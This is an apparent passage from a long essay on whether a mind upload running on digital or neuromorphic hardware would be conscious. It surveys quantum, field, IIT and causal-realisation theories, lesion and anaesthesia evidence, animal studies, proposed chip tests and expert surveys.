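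Penrose also believes that no computer could calculate how such a collapse turns out, and therefore that no program could reproduce a mind. His main argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such rules are consistent, so they can't just be following such rules themselves. At a 2016 symposium with Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Can computers become conscious?* that he can't just see which systems are consistent. He has to guess, sometimes wrongly, and a program could do the same.

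At the same event, Penrose argued that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm for finding mathematical truths, because it would not have helped our ancestors escape from sabre-toothed tigers. He concluded that selection gave us a general capacity for understanding, which he thinks isn't algorithmic. Aaronson replied that biological claims that something couldn't have evolved have often been wrong. Penrose's argument also doesn't rule out that a general capacity for understanding is itself an algorithm.

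The proposal also faces a physical problem, because contact with the surroundings quickly destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and the brain is warm and wet. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds in a neuron that was both firing and not firing, and about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule. To last 25 milliseconds, a superposition would have to survive 250 billion times as long as he estimated for microtubules.

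Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, with states about 24 nanometres apart instead of shifts no larger than an atomic nucleus. Their own calculation gave a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short. They reached the necessary range only by assuming that ordered water and gel around the microtubules provided extra protection. Nobody has observed a superposition of this kind lasting that long in a living neuron.

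Two experiments published in 2024 revived interest in microtubules. In one, researchers shone ultraviolet light on purified microtubules and found signs of superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together as a single quantum system. In the other, a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, then an anaesthetic gas. After receiving the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Researchers treat the loss of this reflex as a sign of unconsciousness.

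The first experiment is evidence that some quantum effects can survive in microtubules at ordinary temperatures. But it didn't test whether neurons use superradiance, and superradiance is quite different from a superposition that gravity collapses. The second experiment suggests that microtubules influence how an anaesthetic works. Since neurons also use microtubules to transport supplies, the drug might have changed the rats' response to the anaesthetic through entirely classical processes.

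### Could a quantum effect be an accidental detail?

Even if neurons rely on a quantum effect, that reliance might be an accident of evolution. Many biologists think that robins sense the Earth's magnetic field through delicate quantum states of electrons in a protein in their eyes, but a compass can show north without those states. If a quantum effect in the brain only moved energy efficiently or supplied randomness, an upload could probably do the same job on classical hardware.

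The brain would be much harder to replace with classical hardware if it used superpositions to compute. A full description of 300 quantum bits can require 2^300 numbers, about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An upload on classical hardware might then be possible in principle but impractical, and its builder would need a quantum computer.

If Penrose and Hameroff are right that collapse produces experience, an uploaded mind's hardware would have to undergo the right sort of collapse for the mind to be conscious. Calculating the brain's behaviour would not be enough, even with a quantum computer. There is currently no good evidence that the brain computes with superpositions, or that their collapse has anything to do with experience.

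### Does the brain have a clean digital layer?

Quantum physics could also limit uploading in a less exotic way. Aaronson sees no evidence that the brain processes information in anything but a classical way. But Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, asks whether the brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is an approximate description of a system that meets three conditions:

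- An outside observer could obtain it, in principle, without destroying the system.
- It predicts very accurately what the system will do in given surroundings.
- Any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with known statistics.

A Geiger counter has such a layer. Nobody can predict its individual clicks, but two counters beside identical radioactive sources click with the same statistics. Aaronson considers it an open question whether an animal's brain has such a layer too.

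Cerullo (2016), in *Scott Aaronson 谈到量子力学与脑部保存、上传和身份识别的相关性*, asked Aaronson how quantum mechanics affects uploading. Aaronson pointed out that even standard models of neurons treat firing as partly random. The exact quantum state of one sodium channel might influence whether a neuron fires, and the effect might grow until it changed a decision. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Destroying the brain during the scan wouldn't solve the problem, because measuring a quantum state reveals only part of the information in it.

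If those details mattered, an upload might behave like the original in most situations but not all. Aaronson cares about this mainly because of personal identity. He told Cerullo that making such a copy might or might not create a second consciousness, so the lack of a digital layer wouldn't by itself show that an upload felt nothing.

Knight (2019) goes further in *Killing Science Fiction*, arguing that nobody could copy a conscious state or simulate it on a digital computer. He reasons that every quantum measurement leaves a lasting trace, so a physical state can't be separated from its history. But he allows that many physical states could produce the same conscious state, so his conclusion requires that experience itself depends on this history. It is hard to believe that experience depends on every molecular event in a brain.

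A conjecture by Aaronson would rule out digital uploads more directly. He suggests that a conscious system may have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, in a way that nobody could reverse. He admits that he has no convincing argument for this from first principles, but the idea is attractive because it would dispose of several puzzles.

One of these puzzles is whether an encrypted simulation of a brain would be conscious. Cryptographers can run a program on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Suppose somebody ran a simulated brain this way and kept the only key in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer would seem to be turning one meaningless string of symbols into another. On Aaronson's conjecture, it wouldn't be conscious, because a clean digital description would capture everything relevant that it did.

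A strange implication can still be true, though, so avoiding it is only a modest advantage. A builder could also connect an upload to a Geiger counter, whose clicks are amplified microscopic events. Aaronson would count the clicks as part of the upload's surroundings rather than the upload itself. It is unclear why that boundary should matter so much if noise from either side has the same effects on the upload's thoughts.

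### Does unified experience need a physical field?

When a red ball bounces past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet we experience a single ball. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks the brain's electromagnetic field solves it. Active neurons produce electric fields that overlap, and he proposes that the combined field brings together information scattered among the cells. In his theory, this field is conscious and influences which neurons fire next.

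The field has some influence. Experiments on slices of rat brain in 2011 found that weak electric fields could alter the timing of spikes, even though they changed the voltage inside a neuron by less than half a millivolt. Campero and colleagues also describe a study in which neurons that processed an image fired in synchrony when an animal attended to the image, and out of step when it didn't. Neurons that fire together produce a stronger combined field, so McFadden would expect this result. But we would also expect it if synchronised spikes simply had more effect on the cells that received them.

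As with the electrical rhythms that interest Godfrey-Smith, a builder could include the field's effects on firing in a digital upload. If the tissue conducts electricity evenly, the voltage V that neurons produce at a nearby point is approximately:

V = (1 / 4πσ) × (I₁/r₁ + I₂/r₂ + …)

Each I is the current leaving or entering a small part of a cell, each r is that part's distance from the point, and σ is how well the tissue conducts. The program could calculate V around each neuron and adjust that neuron's firing accordingly.

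McFadden nevertheless predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious, because he thinks experience needs the physical electromagnetic field, not a calculation of it. A computer has its own electromagnetic fields, but their pattern reflects the activity of its transistors, not the layout of the simulated brain.

His strongest argument is that a field seems to be a single thing, whereas neurons are separate. But a field has different values at different places, so it isn't obvious why it would combine colour with shape any better than a network does. A field also has no sharp edge, so if the brain's field is conscious, we need to know why the experience doesn't include the fields of nearby people and electrical wires. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy suggest that the field's topology, roughly how its regions connect or close on themselves, could give it real boundaries.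 This might answer the objection, but there is little evidence that such boundaries match anyone's experience.

Another difficulty for McFadden's field theory comes from people who have had the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain cut. In some experiments, one half can't report what the other has seen, although the two still lie side by side. This suggests that sharing information between the halves depends heavily on connections between neurons. McFadden could reply that these cases don't refute him, because cutting the fibres also disrupts the synchrony that gives rise to a shared field.

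Functionalists also have trouble with unity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined gradually inserting insulation along the middle of every wire in a computer, until there were two thinner computers running the same program. If the original was conscious, there would presumably be two experiences at the end, but it is hard to say when the second one began. This is a puzzle about how to count minds. It doesn't show that the original computer had no experience, just as we can't conclude that there were no cells because a dividing cell has no exact moment when it becomes two.

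Someone who accepts McFadden's theory could still hope for an upload on different hardware. Thompson suspected that his evolved circuit used electromagnetic coupling between unconnected cells, so a chip might be able to use its own electromagnetic field in its operation. Ordinary neuromorphic chips generally aren't built to do this.

### Chaos and the missing decimal places

A neuron's voltage can vary continuously, while a digital computer stores it to a limited number of digits. In a chaotic system, the rounding errors grow. A simple example is the rule:

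x(t+1) = 4x(t) × (1 − x(t))

If x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there but jumps around unpredictably. A small error roughly doubles at each step on average. An ordinary computer stores numbers to about 16 digits, so an initial error of 10^-16 ruins the prediction after around 53 steps. Using twice as many digits would only delay this until about step 106.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between the brain, the body and the environment, which a digital computer can only approximate. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) accept that the brain and the computer may follow different paths. They reply that a chaotic system's behaviour still stays within a characteristic pattern called an attractor, and that a computer can often reproduce that pattern's long-term statistics.

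In the example, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 from almost any starting point. A computer will get this fraction right even though its individual values soon become wrong. Similarly, climate models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2060, but they can estimate how often it will rain there.

The comparison has limits. A climate model with the wrong physics can have the wrong statistics too, so digital storage is harmless only if the rest of the model is good enough. A person's thoughts also depend on particular memories, not just on averages. But an upload with accurate memories would need identical thoughts only if it had to reproduce the original's exact stream of experience.

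The brain probably can't use unlimited precision. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random noise blurs it by 0.1 millivolts. The rest of the brain could then reliably distinguish only about 1,000 levels, which a computer can represent with ten bits.

A stronger version of the objection is that some continuous processes can't be computed at all. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that certain equations have uncomputable solutions even when their starting conditions are computable. These results rely on exact, carefully constructed starting conditions. Campero and colleagues say we don't yet know whether brains do anything uncomputable. Aaronson told a sceptical biologist that he could simulate a brain atom by atom, given a big enough computer and the right starting conditions, unless some new law of physics prevented it.

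Consciousness might still depend on continuous quantities themselves. The height of the mercury in an old thermometer is an analogue representation of temperature because it rises and falls with the temperature, whereas a digital display uses numerals. If consciousness needs analogue representations, digital computers couldn't support it, but analogue neuromorphic chips might, so uploading could still be possible on different hardware.

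### Physical causes in integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, and measures this integration with a quantity called Φ (phi). Suppose two lamps each copy the other's state at every step. Anyone who knows both current states can predict both next states. If the connections are cut and each lamp receives random signals instead, its current state doesn't help predict its next one. The connected lamps therefore do something together that they can't do separately. If each lamp copied only itself, the cut would make no difference, and Φ would be zero.

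The full calculation compares many ways of dividing a system to find the one that makes the least difference. According to the theory's exclusion postulate, when sets of parts overlap, only the one with the highest integration is conscious, and at only one level of detail.

On this theory, two systems can do the same thing but differ in consciousness. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small circuits that each give an output after receiving eight inputs. The circuits step through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their parts are connected differently. One has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third splits into smaller units. In a network where signals only move forwards, Φ is zero, however intelligently the network behaves.

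A digital computer could therefore run a perfect simulation of a brain without being conscious as that brain is. Its program might describe billions of neurons that constantly affect one another, but its transistors interact in a much more limited way. Defenders of IIT calculate that a conventional computer breaks up into many small units, each with very little Φ. Chalmers has asked why the simulated neurons couldn't form a more integrated system at a higher level of description. Campero and colleagues answer that the simulated neurons affect one another only through the hardware, so Φ stays low at the higher level too.

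The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter of IIT, has suggested that neuromorphic hardware with the right physical connections could be conscious. Under IIT, a builder could leave out glutamate, cells and metabolism, but not the physical pattern of causes. Even a neuron that isn't firing might be essential, because its ability to affect other cells contributes to the whole. Removing it could change the person's experience without changing the brain's activity at the time.

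IIT has some implausible consequences. Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him* recounts Aaronson's argument that a simple storage device, such as a compact disc, could have a higher Φ than a human. When Aaronson raised the similar case of a large grid of logic gates, Tononi accepted that it would be conscious. Our intuitions about grids may be wrong, but a theory needs strong evidence to overturn them.

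That evidence is hard to get. There are over 10^90 ways to divide even the roundworm's 302 neurons into two groups, so nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. A large study published in 2025 tested predictions from IIT and a rival theory, and the results challenged both. For example, the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that supporters of IIT had predicted. IIT gives a clear reason to prefer neuromorphic chips, but we shouldn't be confident that the theory is true.

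### When is a simulation the real thing?

Several of these objections share the thought that a simulation isn't the real thing. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that this thought confuses several relations between a computer and a brain:

- A computer *simulates* a brain if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the brain's.
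- It *implements* the brain's computation if its physical states change in the corresponding way, including for inputs it doesn't actually receive.
- It *realises* the computation if, in addition, those states are real causal divisions within the machine, and not just groupings that an observer has chosen.
- It *duplicates* the brain if it also has the relevant physical constitution.

They think that consciousness, if it is computational, requires realisation but not duplication. Simulation alone is too weak, because with a clever enough code somebody could interpret the atoms of a rock as standing for the states of a mind.

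*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, the companion paper by Ma and Kanai (2026), gives two requirements for a computation to belong to the system itself. The computation must stay the same when an observer renames the system's parts, and it must be reflected in what happens when someone changes one of those parts. Whether a gate counts as AND or OR fails the first requirement, because it can depend on how people label the gate's voltages.

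Kanai and Ma illustrate realisation with a tiny system that has two parts, x and y, and an input u, each either 0 or 1:

x(t+1) = y(t) and y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If everything starts at 0 and no input arrives, the output, x, stays at 0. But if someone sets y to 1 directly, x alternates between 0 and 1.

A machine with two memory cells that follow these rules will respond in the same way. A lookup table that lists the right output for every sequence of inputs also responds identically, but it has no y to change. A third machine that used a new component for y at every step would produce the same outputs too, but nobody could hold y at 1 by fixing a single component. Kanai and Ma count only the machine with two memory cells as a realisation of the original.

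It is unclear which of these machines a digital upload would resemble. Changing the number that represents a neuron's voltage would alter what the simulated brain did next, much as stimulating the neuron would in a biological brain. The processor also handles the bits of that number together, so their grouping doesn't depend only on the programmer's interpretation. But computers often move data between memory locations, and when they do, no single physical part would play the neuron's role throughout. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could meet their standard.

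Their main result is that if consciousness depends only on this causal organisation, anything with that organisation has the same kind of consciousness. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result can't persuade somebody who thinks that fields or living cells matter in themselves, but that person must still identify what the simulation lacks.

IIT's supporters can argue that a computer simulating a brain wouldn't be conscious by pointing to the computer's physical parts. Kanai and Ma reply that treating transistors as the basic units is a choice made by an outside observer, and that the machine's natural units might be combinations of transistors. They also don't accept IIT's exclusion postulate, which says that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If it can be conscious at several, the simulated brain might have experiences whatever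 hardware it ran on. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the exclusion postulate, for which there is no independent evidence.

Ma and Kanai point out that a simulation of a chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that uses light to make sugar, makes no sugar. Neither this example nor Block's machine that computes freezing without producing ice settles whether a simulation of a brain would also fail to produce consciousness.

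### Which hardware does each view permit?

Each row of the table assumes that its view is correct and that the upload reproduces the brain's activity accurately. The rows shouldn't be counted up to decide the question, since Campero and colleagues warn against treating the number of objections as evidence in itself. On some of these views, a digital neuromorphic chip may be no better than an ordinary computer.

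| View | Conscious upload on a digital computer? | On a neuromorphic chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, if it runs the right computation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism (Kanai and Ma) | Possibly, if the machine realises the brain's causal organisation | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Integrated information theory | No | Possibly, with the right physical connections |
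| Analogue processing is essential | No | Possibly, if the chip is analogue |
| Electromagnetic field theory (McFadden) | No | Only if the chip's own field combines the information |
| Irreversible amplification (Aaronson's conjecture) | No | Only if the chip has no clean digital layer |
| Quantum collapse (Penrose and Hameroff) | No | No |
| Fine-grained functionalism (Cao, Godfrey-Smith) | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless the chip does far more of what neurons do |
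| Electrochemical signalling is essential (Block's main candidate) | No | No, if the chip is purely electronic |
| Life is necessary in itself (the view Seth leans towards) | No | No, unless the chip counts as alive |

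## How could anyone tell that too much had been removed?

An upload that had lost its consciousness might still talk and work as before, so its builders couldn't rely on its behaviour to detect the loss. Some of the other evidence they could use comes from people whose brains have lost parts or stopped working normally.

### People with large parts missing

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the neurons in a human brain, and a few people are born without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman whose scans showed no trace of a cerebellum. She first stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and she never ran or jumped. Her speech was slurred and she had a mild mental impairment. But she understood language, was married with a daughter, and could tell her doctors about her dizziness.

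Other people without a cerebellum have been more impaired. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) describes a 26-year-old woman who had trouble judging time and could not learn to blink at a tone that signaled a puff of air. By then, researchers knew of only eleven living cases. Many people with the condition die young, so the adults who are scanned are probably among the least affected.

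Cases of people born without a cerebellum suggest that a person can be conscious without most of the usual number of neurons. But a builder couldn't assume that it is safe to leave the cerebellum out of an ordinary person's upload, because these patients' brains developed without one, and other regions had years to take over some of its work.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes brain scans of six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. The adults' verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 (the average is 100). In the remaining hemisphere, regions that normally work together still did so, but the links between networks were unusually strong.

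Kliemann and colleagues chose people who were doing well. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) covers a less selective group. Among the 22 patients with a full IQ score, scores ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, though epilepsy and the original brain damage probably also lowered them. Adults can recover well too. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after a stroke led to the operation.

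All these patients lost whole brain regions, but the tissue they kept had its usual cells, molecules and metabolism. An upload would keep every region but lose the biology. People who are conscious with half a brain show that consciousness can survive losing many of the brain's parts. They provide very little evidence about whether it could also survive losing an ingredient found in every part, such as ATP or the cell membrane.

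### A living hemisphere that can't report

In one version of the operation, called hemispherotomy, surgeons cut a hemisphere's connections but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The tissue stays alive, but it receives almost nothing from the senses and can no longer move the body, so nobody can find out whether it is conscious by asking.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared electrical recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery that isolated the cortex of one hemisphere. After surgery, the connected hemisphere showed activity typical of wakefulness. The isolated cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep, and its activity was concentrated at low frequencies to a degree typical of deep anaesthesia. The researchers provisionally concluded that its awareness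 was reduced or absent.

If the study is right, living cortex with all its biological ingredients can lack consciousness when its activity takes the wrong form. A biological naturalist such as Anil Seth, who co-wrote the study, can accept this, because biological naturalism doesn't imply that all living tissue is conscious.

The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Bauer and colleagues could examine eight isolated hemispheres for the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember, and found that activity in those regions still rose and fell together. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Colombo and colleagues used a computer program to compare two children's isolated hemispheres with the brains of patients who had disorders of consciousness. They report that the closest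 match was with minimally conscious patients.

Neither result shows that an isolated hemisphere has experiences. Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and such networks can persist in comas and under anaesthesia. But the slow waves don't rule out experiences, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

Measures like these would be even less helpful for an upload. Researchers trust them because they usually change when people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia. But an accurate upload of a waking brain would contain simulated voltages with the same frequencies as the original's. It would pass the test because its builder had copied the pattern, whether or not the pattern was enough for experience.

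### What anaesthetics switch off

Anaesthetics take away consciousness while leaving the brain's parts in place, so they can help identify the processes consciousness depends on. In 2020, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to activate the outermost dendrites of large pyramidal neurons in mice. This made the neurons' cell bodies fire more when the mice were awake, but had almost no effect under several different anaesthetics.

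If consciousness depends on this link between the dendrites and the cell body, an upload made of integrate-and-fire neurons would leave out too much, because they have no dendrites. A more detailed model could fix this. The experiment makes the link a good candidate but doesn't prove that consciousness depends on it, because anaesthetics also change many other things in the brain.

Anaesthesia also shows how reports can mislead. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they couldn't signal even if they were awake. In a 2017 study led by Robert Sanders, anaesthetists used an inflated cuff to keep the drug out of one forearm, then asked patients to squeeze a hand. About 5% of them did (12 of 260). Patients who respond this way usually don't remember it later.

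A person can therefore have been conscious and later sincerely deny it. The worry with an upload is the opposite, that it would sincerely claim to be conscious and be wrong. The cuff helped because the patients' brains could already produce a response and only their muscles prevented it. There is no similar technique for an upload that says it is conscious whether or not it is.

### Crows, octopuses and bees

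If a conscious animal lacks some feature of the human brain, that feature can't be necessary for consciousness in general. The mammalian cortex, for example, has up to six layers of cells. Birds have no such cortex, and their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago.

In 2020 Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert tested whether crows have something like conscious perception. They trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint flash. On each trial a flash either appeared or didn't, and the crow then had to wait for a coloured signal to learn whether "yes" meant moving its head or keeping still, so it couldn't prepare a movement while it waited.

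Some flashes were so faint that the crows reported them on some trials and missed them on others. The researchers recorded neurons in a part of the forebrain whose function is similar to that of our prefrontal cortex. Soon after the flash, many neurons responded to how bright it was. During the wait that followed, their activity matched what the crow was about to report, even when the flashes were equally faint. Neurons in monkeys behave similarly.

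If this activity accompanies experience in crows, experience doesn't require the layers of the cortex. It might still require similar circuits. A study by Martin Stacho and colleagues, published at the same time, found that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls form a repeating grid much like the one in mammalian cortex.

Octopuses and insects are more distant relatives. Our last common ancestor with either lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid in one arm. They later avoided the chamber where they had been injected and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic after the injection. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between hot and cool feeders. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the sugar was equally strong in both, but put up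 with the heat for sweeter food. Both results suggest more than a reflex, though neither proves that the animals feel pain.

Comparisons between species are more informative if consciousness evolved in them independently. If it arose separately in vertebrates and octopuses, features that both groups also evolved separately are good candidates for what consciousness requires. Features found in only one group are more likely to be accidents of its history. Even if consciousness arose only once, in a shared ancestor, a feature that some of that ancestor's conscious descendants lack can't be necessary.

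However, all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. A crow, an octopus and a bee all have cells with membranes, ion channels, ATP and chemical synapses. Comparing them may show that consciousness doesn't need a cortex, or glutamate as the main excitatory neurotransmitter, but it can't show that consciousness is possible without cells. The comparison also leaves open whether *humanlike* experience needs some features that other animals lack.

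We also have to infer that these animals are conscious, and any doubt about this carries over to the conclusion. Someone who is 70% confident that octopuses are conscious can be at most 30% confident that consciousness requires a cortex, but they can't rule it out. The reasoning is also somewhat circular. The crow recordings are persuasive partly because crow neurons act like those of monkeys, but to count this as evidence we have to assume that similar activity means similar experience in a differently built brain.

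### Asking a person with a chip

Perhaps the most direct test is the "chip test" that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes in *Artificial You* (2019). While the patient is awake, surgeons replace a part of the brain that seems important for consciousness with a chip, then ask what changed. If the patient reports that some of their experience has gone, as a stroke patient might report losing half their vision, the chip has failed. Engineers could then try other designs. If every attempt failed, this would suggest that chips of that kind can't support consciousness. If the patient noticed no change, Schneider would take that as evidence that such chips can.

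The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a more ambitious version, in which a machine replaces a whole hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, so researchers would ask the person whether they could still see both halves.

In such a test, a patient's report of a problem would be more informative than a report that all was well. If the patient said that the left side of the room had vanished, something would clearly be wrong, although the chip might only be sending the wrong signals. But a chip that sent exactly the right signals would make the patient say that all was well, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel made a similar objection to Schneider's test in 2021. Anyone who doubts that the chip supports experience also has reason to doubt the patient's reports of experience once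 it is in place.

The test would still help find details that matter to function. Suppose engineers built one chip that modelled a neuron's dendrites and another that didn't, without adjusting either to produce the right answers. If patients reported a loss only with the simpler chip, the builder of an upload would know to include dendrites.

Early versions of such implants exist. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who saw simple shapes when researchers stimulated the visual part of her brain through implanted electrodes. Nobody seriously doubts that she saw them. But the electrodes replaced her eyes, and living neurons still received the signals. The case shows that artificial signals can cause an experience, but it leaves open whether an experience can happen in an artificial part.

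Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner also proposed a test that needs no surgery. They would question an AI about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies, which people seem to grasp easily because they have experiences. The AI must not have learned about consciousness from humans, or it could just repeat what they say. The test therefore can't be used on uploads, which would remember a lifetime of human conversation.

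### Which claims about biology can experiments test?

Klatzmann and Doerig use the chip problem to divide biological naturalism into two types. According to type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. According to type B, biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that machines can't match. Every version must be one or the other, though it isn't always clear which. Block's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how a computation is carried out would be type A. Cao's doubts about whether a chip could do everything a neuron does are closer to type B.

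They argue that no experiment could support type A. Scientists find out what affects consciousness by comparing their measurements with what people say and do. If a machine processes information as a brain does, it will say and do the same things, so every experiment will come out the same way for both. The results therefore can't support a theory on which only one of them is conscious.

This reasoning is related to the "unfolding argument", which Doerig and three colleagues published in 2019 against integrated information theory. That theory gives a network no consciousness if its signals only move forwards. But any network with loops can be "unfolded" into one without loops that gives the same outputs for a limited time. For example, a unit can add up a series of inputs u by feeding its total s back into itself:

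s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t)

If the running total s starts at 0 and the inputs are 2, 5 and 1, it ends at 8. A chain of three units can do the same sum without a loop. The first passes on 2, the second adds 5 to get 7, and the third adds 1 to get 8.

The unfolded version of a brain would be enormous, since running it for one second in one-millisecond steps would take about 1,000 copies of the whole network. But it would give the same answers about its experiences as the original, even though, according to integrated information theory, it would have no experiences. Doerig and his colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable.

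Their critics reply that a theory doesn't have to be tested on every system it covers. Astronomers believe there are galaxies too far away for their light ever to reach us, because theories that pass tests nearby imply that they exist. In the same way, we could test a theory of consciousness on humans and, if it did well enough, apply it to unfolded networks or uploads. But a rival theory could make the same predictions about every human and different ones about uploads. The experiments would then support both equally, and we would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

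A volunteer couldn't settle the question by getting a chip either, because if their brain processed information as before, they would conclude that nothing had changed, even if something had.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that type A could be true but call it "scientifically inert". That is a reason for scientists to work on something else, but not a reason to think an upload would be conscious. Functionalism has the same problem, because the claim that a patient with a perfect chip keeps their experience predicts the same reports as the claim that they lose it. So, by this argument, reports can't count as evidence for or against consciousness in such an upload.

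In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set aside theories on which nobody could discover how experience relates to a system's organisation. They say they do this for reasons of method, not because such theories must be false. Their model combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on what the person assumes. An upload would probably do well on behaviour and computation, so the verdict on it would depend mostly on whether those are what matter for consciousness.

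Type B can be tested, but its supporters have to show both that only living things can have a particular feature and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think that nobody has yet shown both. For example, experimental evidence links the way dendrites combine signals to consciousness, but no one has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in that way. Other proposals identify a feature that would be extremely hard to build into a machine, without showing that it affects consciousness.

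A good test would vary one feature and predict when consciousness comes and goes. Someone who thinks chaotic activity is essential, for example, should predict which changes in it would make a person stop seeing a faint picture, and then check. The results would help a builder decide what to include. They would also make type B less of an obstacle to uploading if the important feature turned out to be one that engineers could copy.

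### What do experts believe?

Because there is no decisive test, some researchers have asked experts for their opinions. Caviola and Saad asked 67 participants how likely it was that some brain simulations "could, in principle, have subjective experiences". The median answer was 88% and the mean was 81%. For machine learning systems, such as language models, the median was 70%. The question didn't specify how detailed the simulation would be, so somebody could answer 100% and still think that leaving out a single type of ion channel would prevent consciousness.

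In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival to take a survey, and 22 took part. The researchers asked respondents to imagine an emulation of themselves "done optimally", possibly on neuromorphic hardware. Thirteen (59%) mostly or fully expected it to be "revival and allow for continuity of experience", and three more leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not. The low response rate limits the survey, and people who choose this work are likely to be unusually hopeful about revival.

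One of these respondents pointed out that asking the emulation wouldn't help, because its answer would reflect the original person's opinions. A faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too, while a copy of someone with philosophical doubts would presumably be upset to learn what it was running on.

Philosophers are less optimistic about uploading. In a 2020 survey with 1,785 respondents, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Among those who answered, about 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and 28% accepted or leaned towards survival. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a replica from new matter. McKenzie and colleagues report that 40% chose death and 35% chose survival.

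Both cases involve a copy, so doubts about whether a copy is the same person apply to both. The extra pessimism about uploading may therefore reflect doubts about digital hardware, though different philosophers may have answered the two questions. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, slightly more than the 35% who accepted or leaned towards the view that flies are.

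These figures show that informed people disagree, and that few of them think a conscious upload is impossible. They are weak evidence about which details an upload needs, because none of the respondents has seen an upload and most of the questions didn't mention particular details.

### Could consciousness disappear without anyone noticing?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Nick Bostrom, 2004) describes how a whole society might lose consciousness by removing too much. In Bostrom's scenario, uploads compete for work and resources. An upload could save money by handing some of its mental tasks to specialised programs that did them better, and uploads that did this would outcompete those that didn't. Eventually there might be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody experienced anything.

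Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the computing power needed for one upload that models the concentrations of signalling chemicals could run ten million uploads that model only spikes. Employers would notice if a simplified upload became bad at its job, but they would have no commercial reason to check whether it still felt anything.

If William James was right that consciousness influences behaviour, removing it might make an upload worse at its work, and competition would then favour uploads that kept it. But a specialised program might do the same work without consciousness, using fewer resources. Pocket calculators, for example, are better at arithmetic than we are, presumably without needing experiences.

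The upload itself could also find the change hard to notice. It might remove one detail, compare itself with an earlier version, find the same memories and opinions, and decide that the simplification was safe. After a hundred such changes, it could still honestly report that every step had passed this test. Keeping the original, detailed version would at least make it possible to go back. But someone would first have to suspect a problem, and on a type A view the simplified uploads would never give anyone a reason to suspect one.
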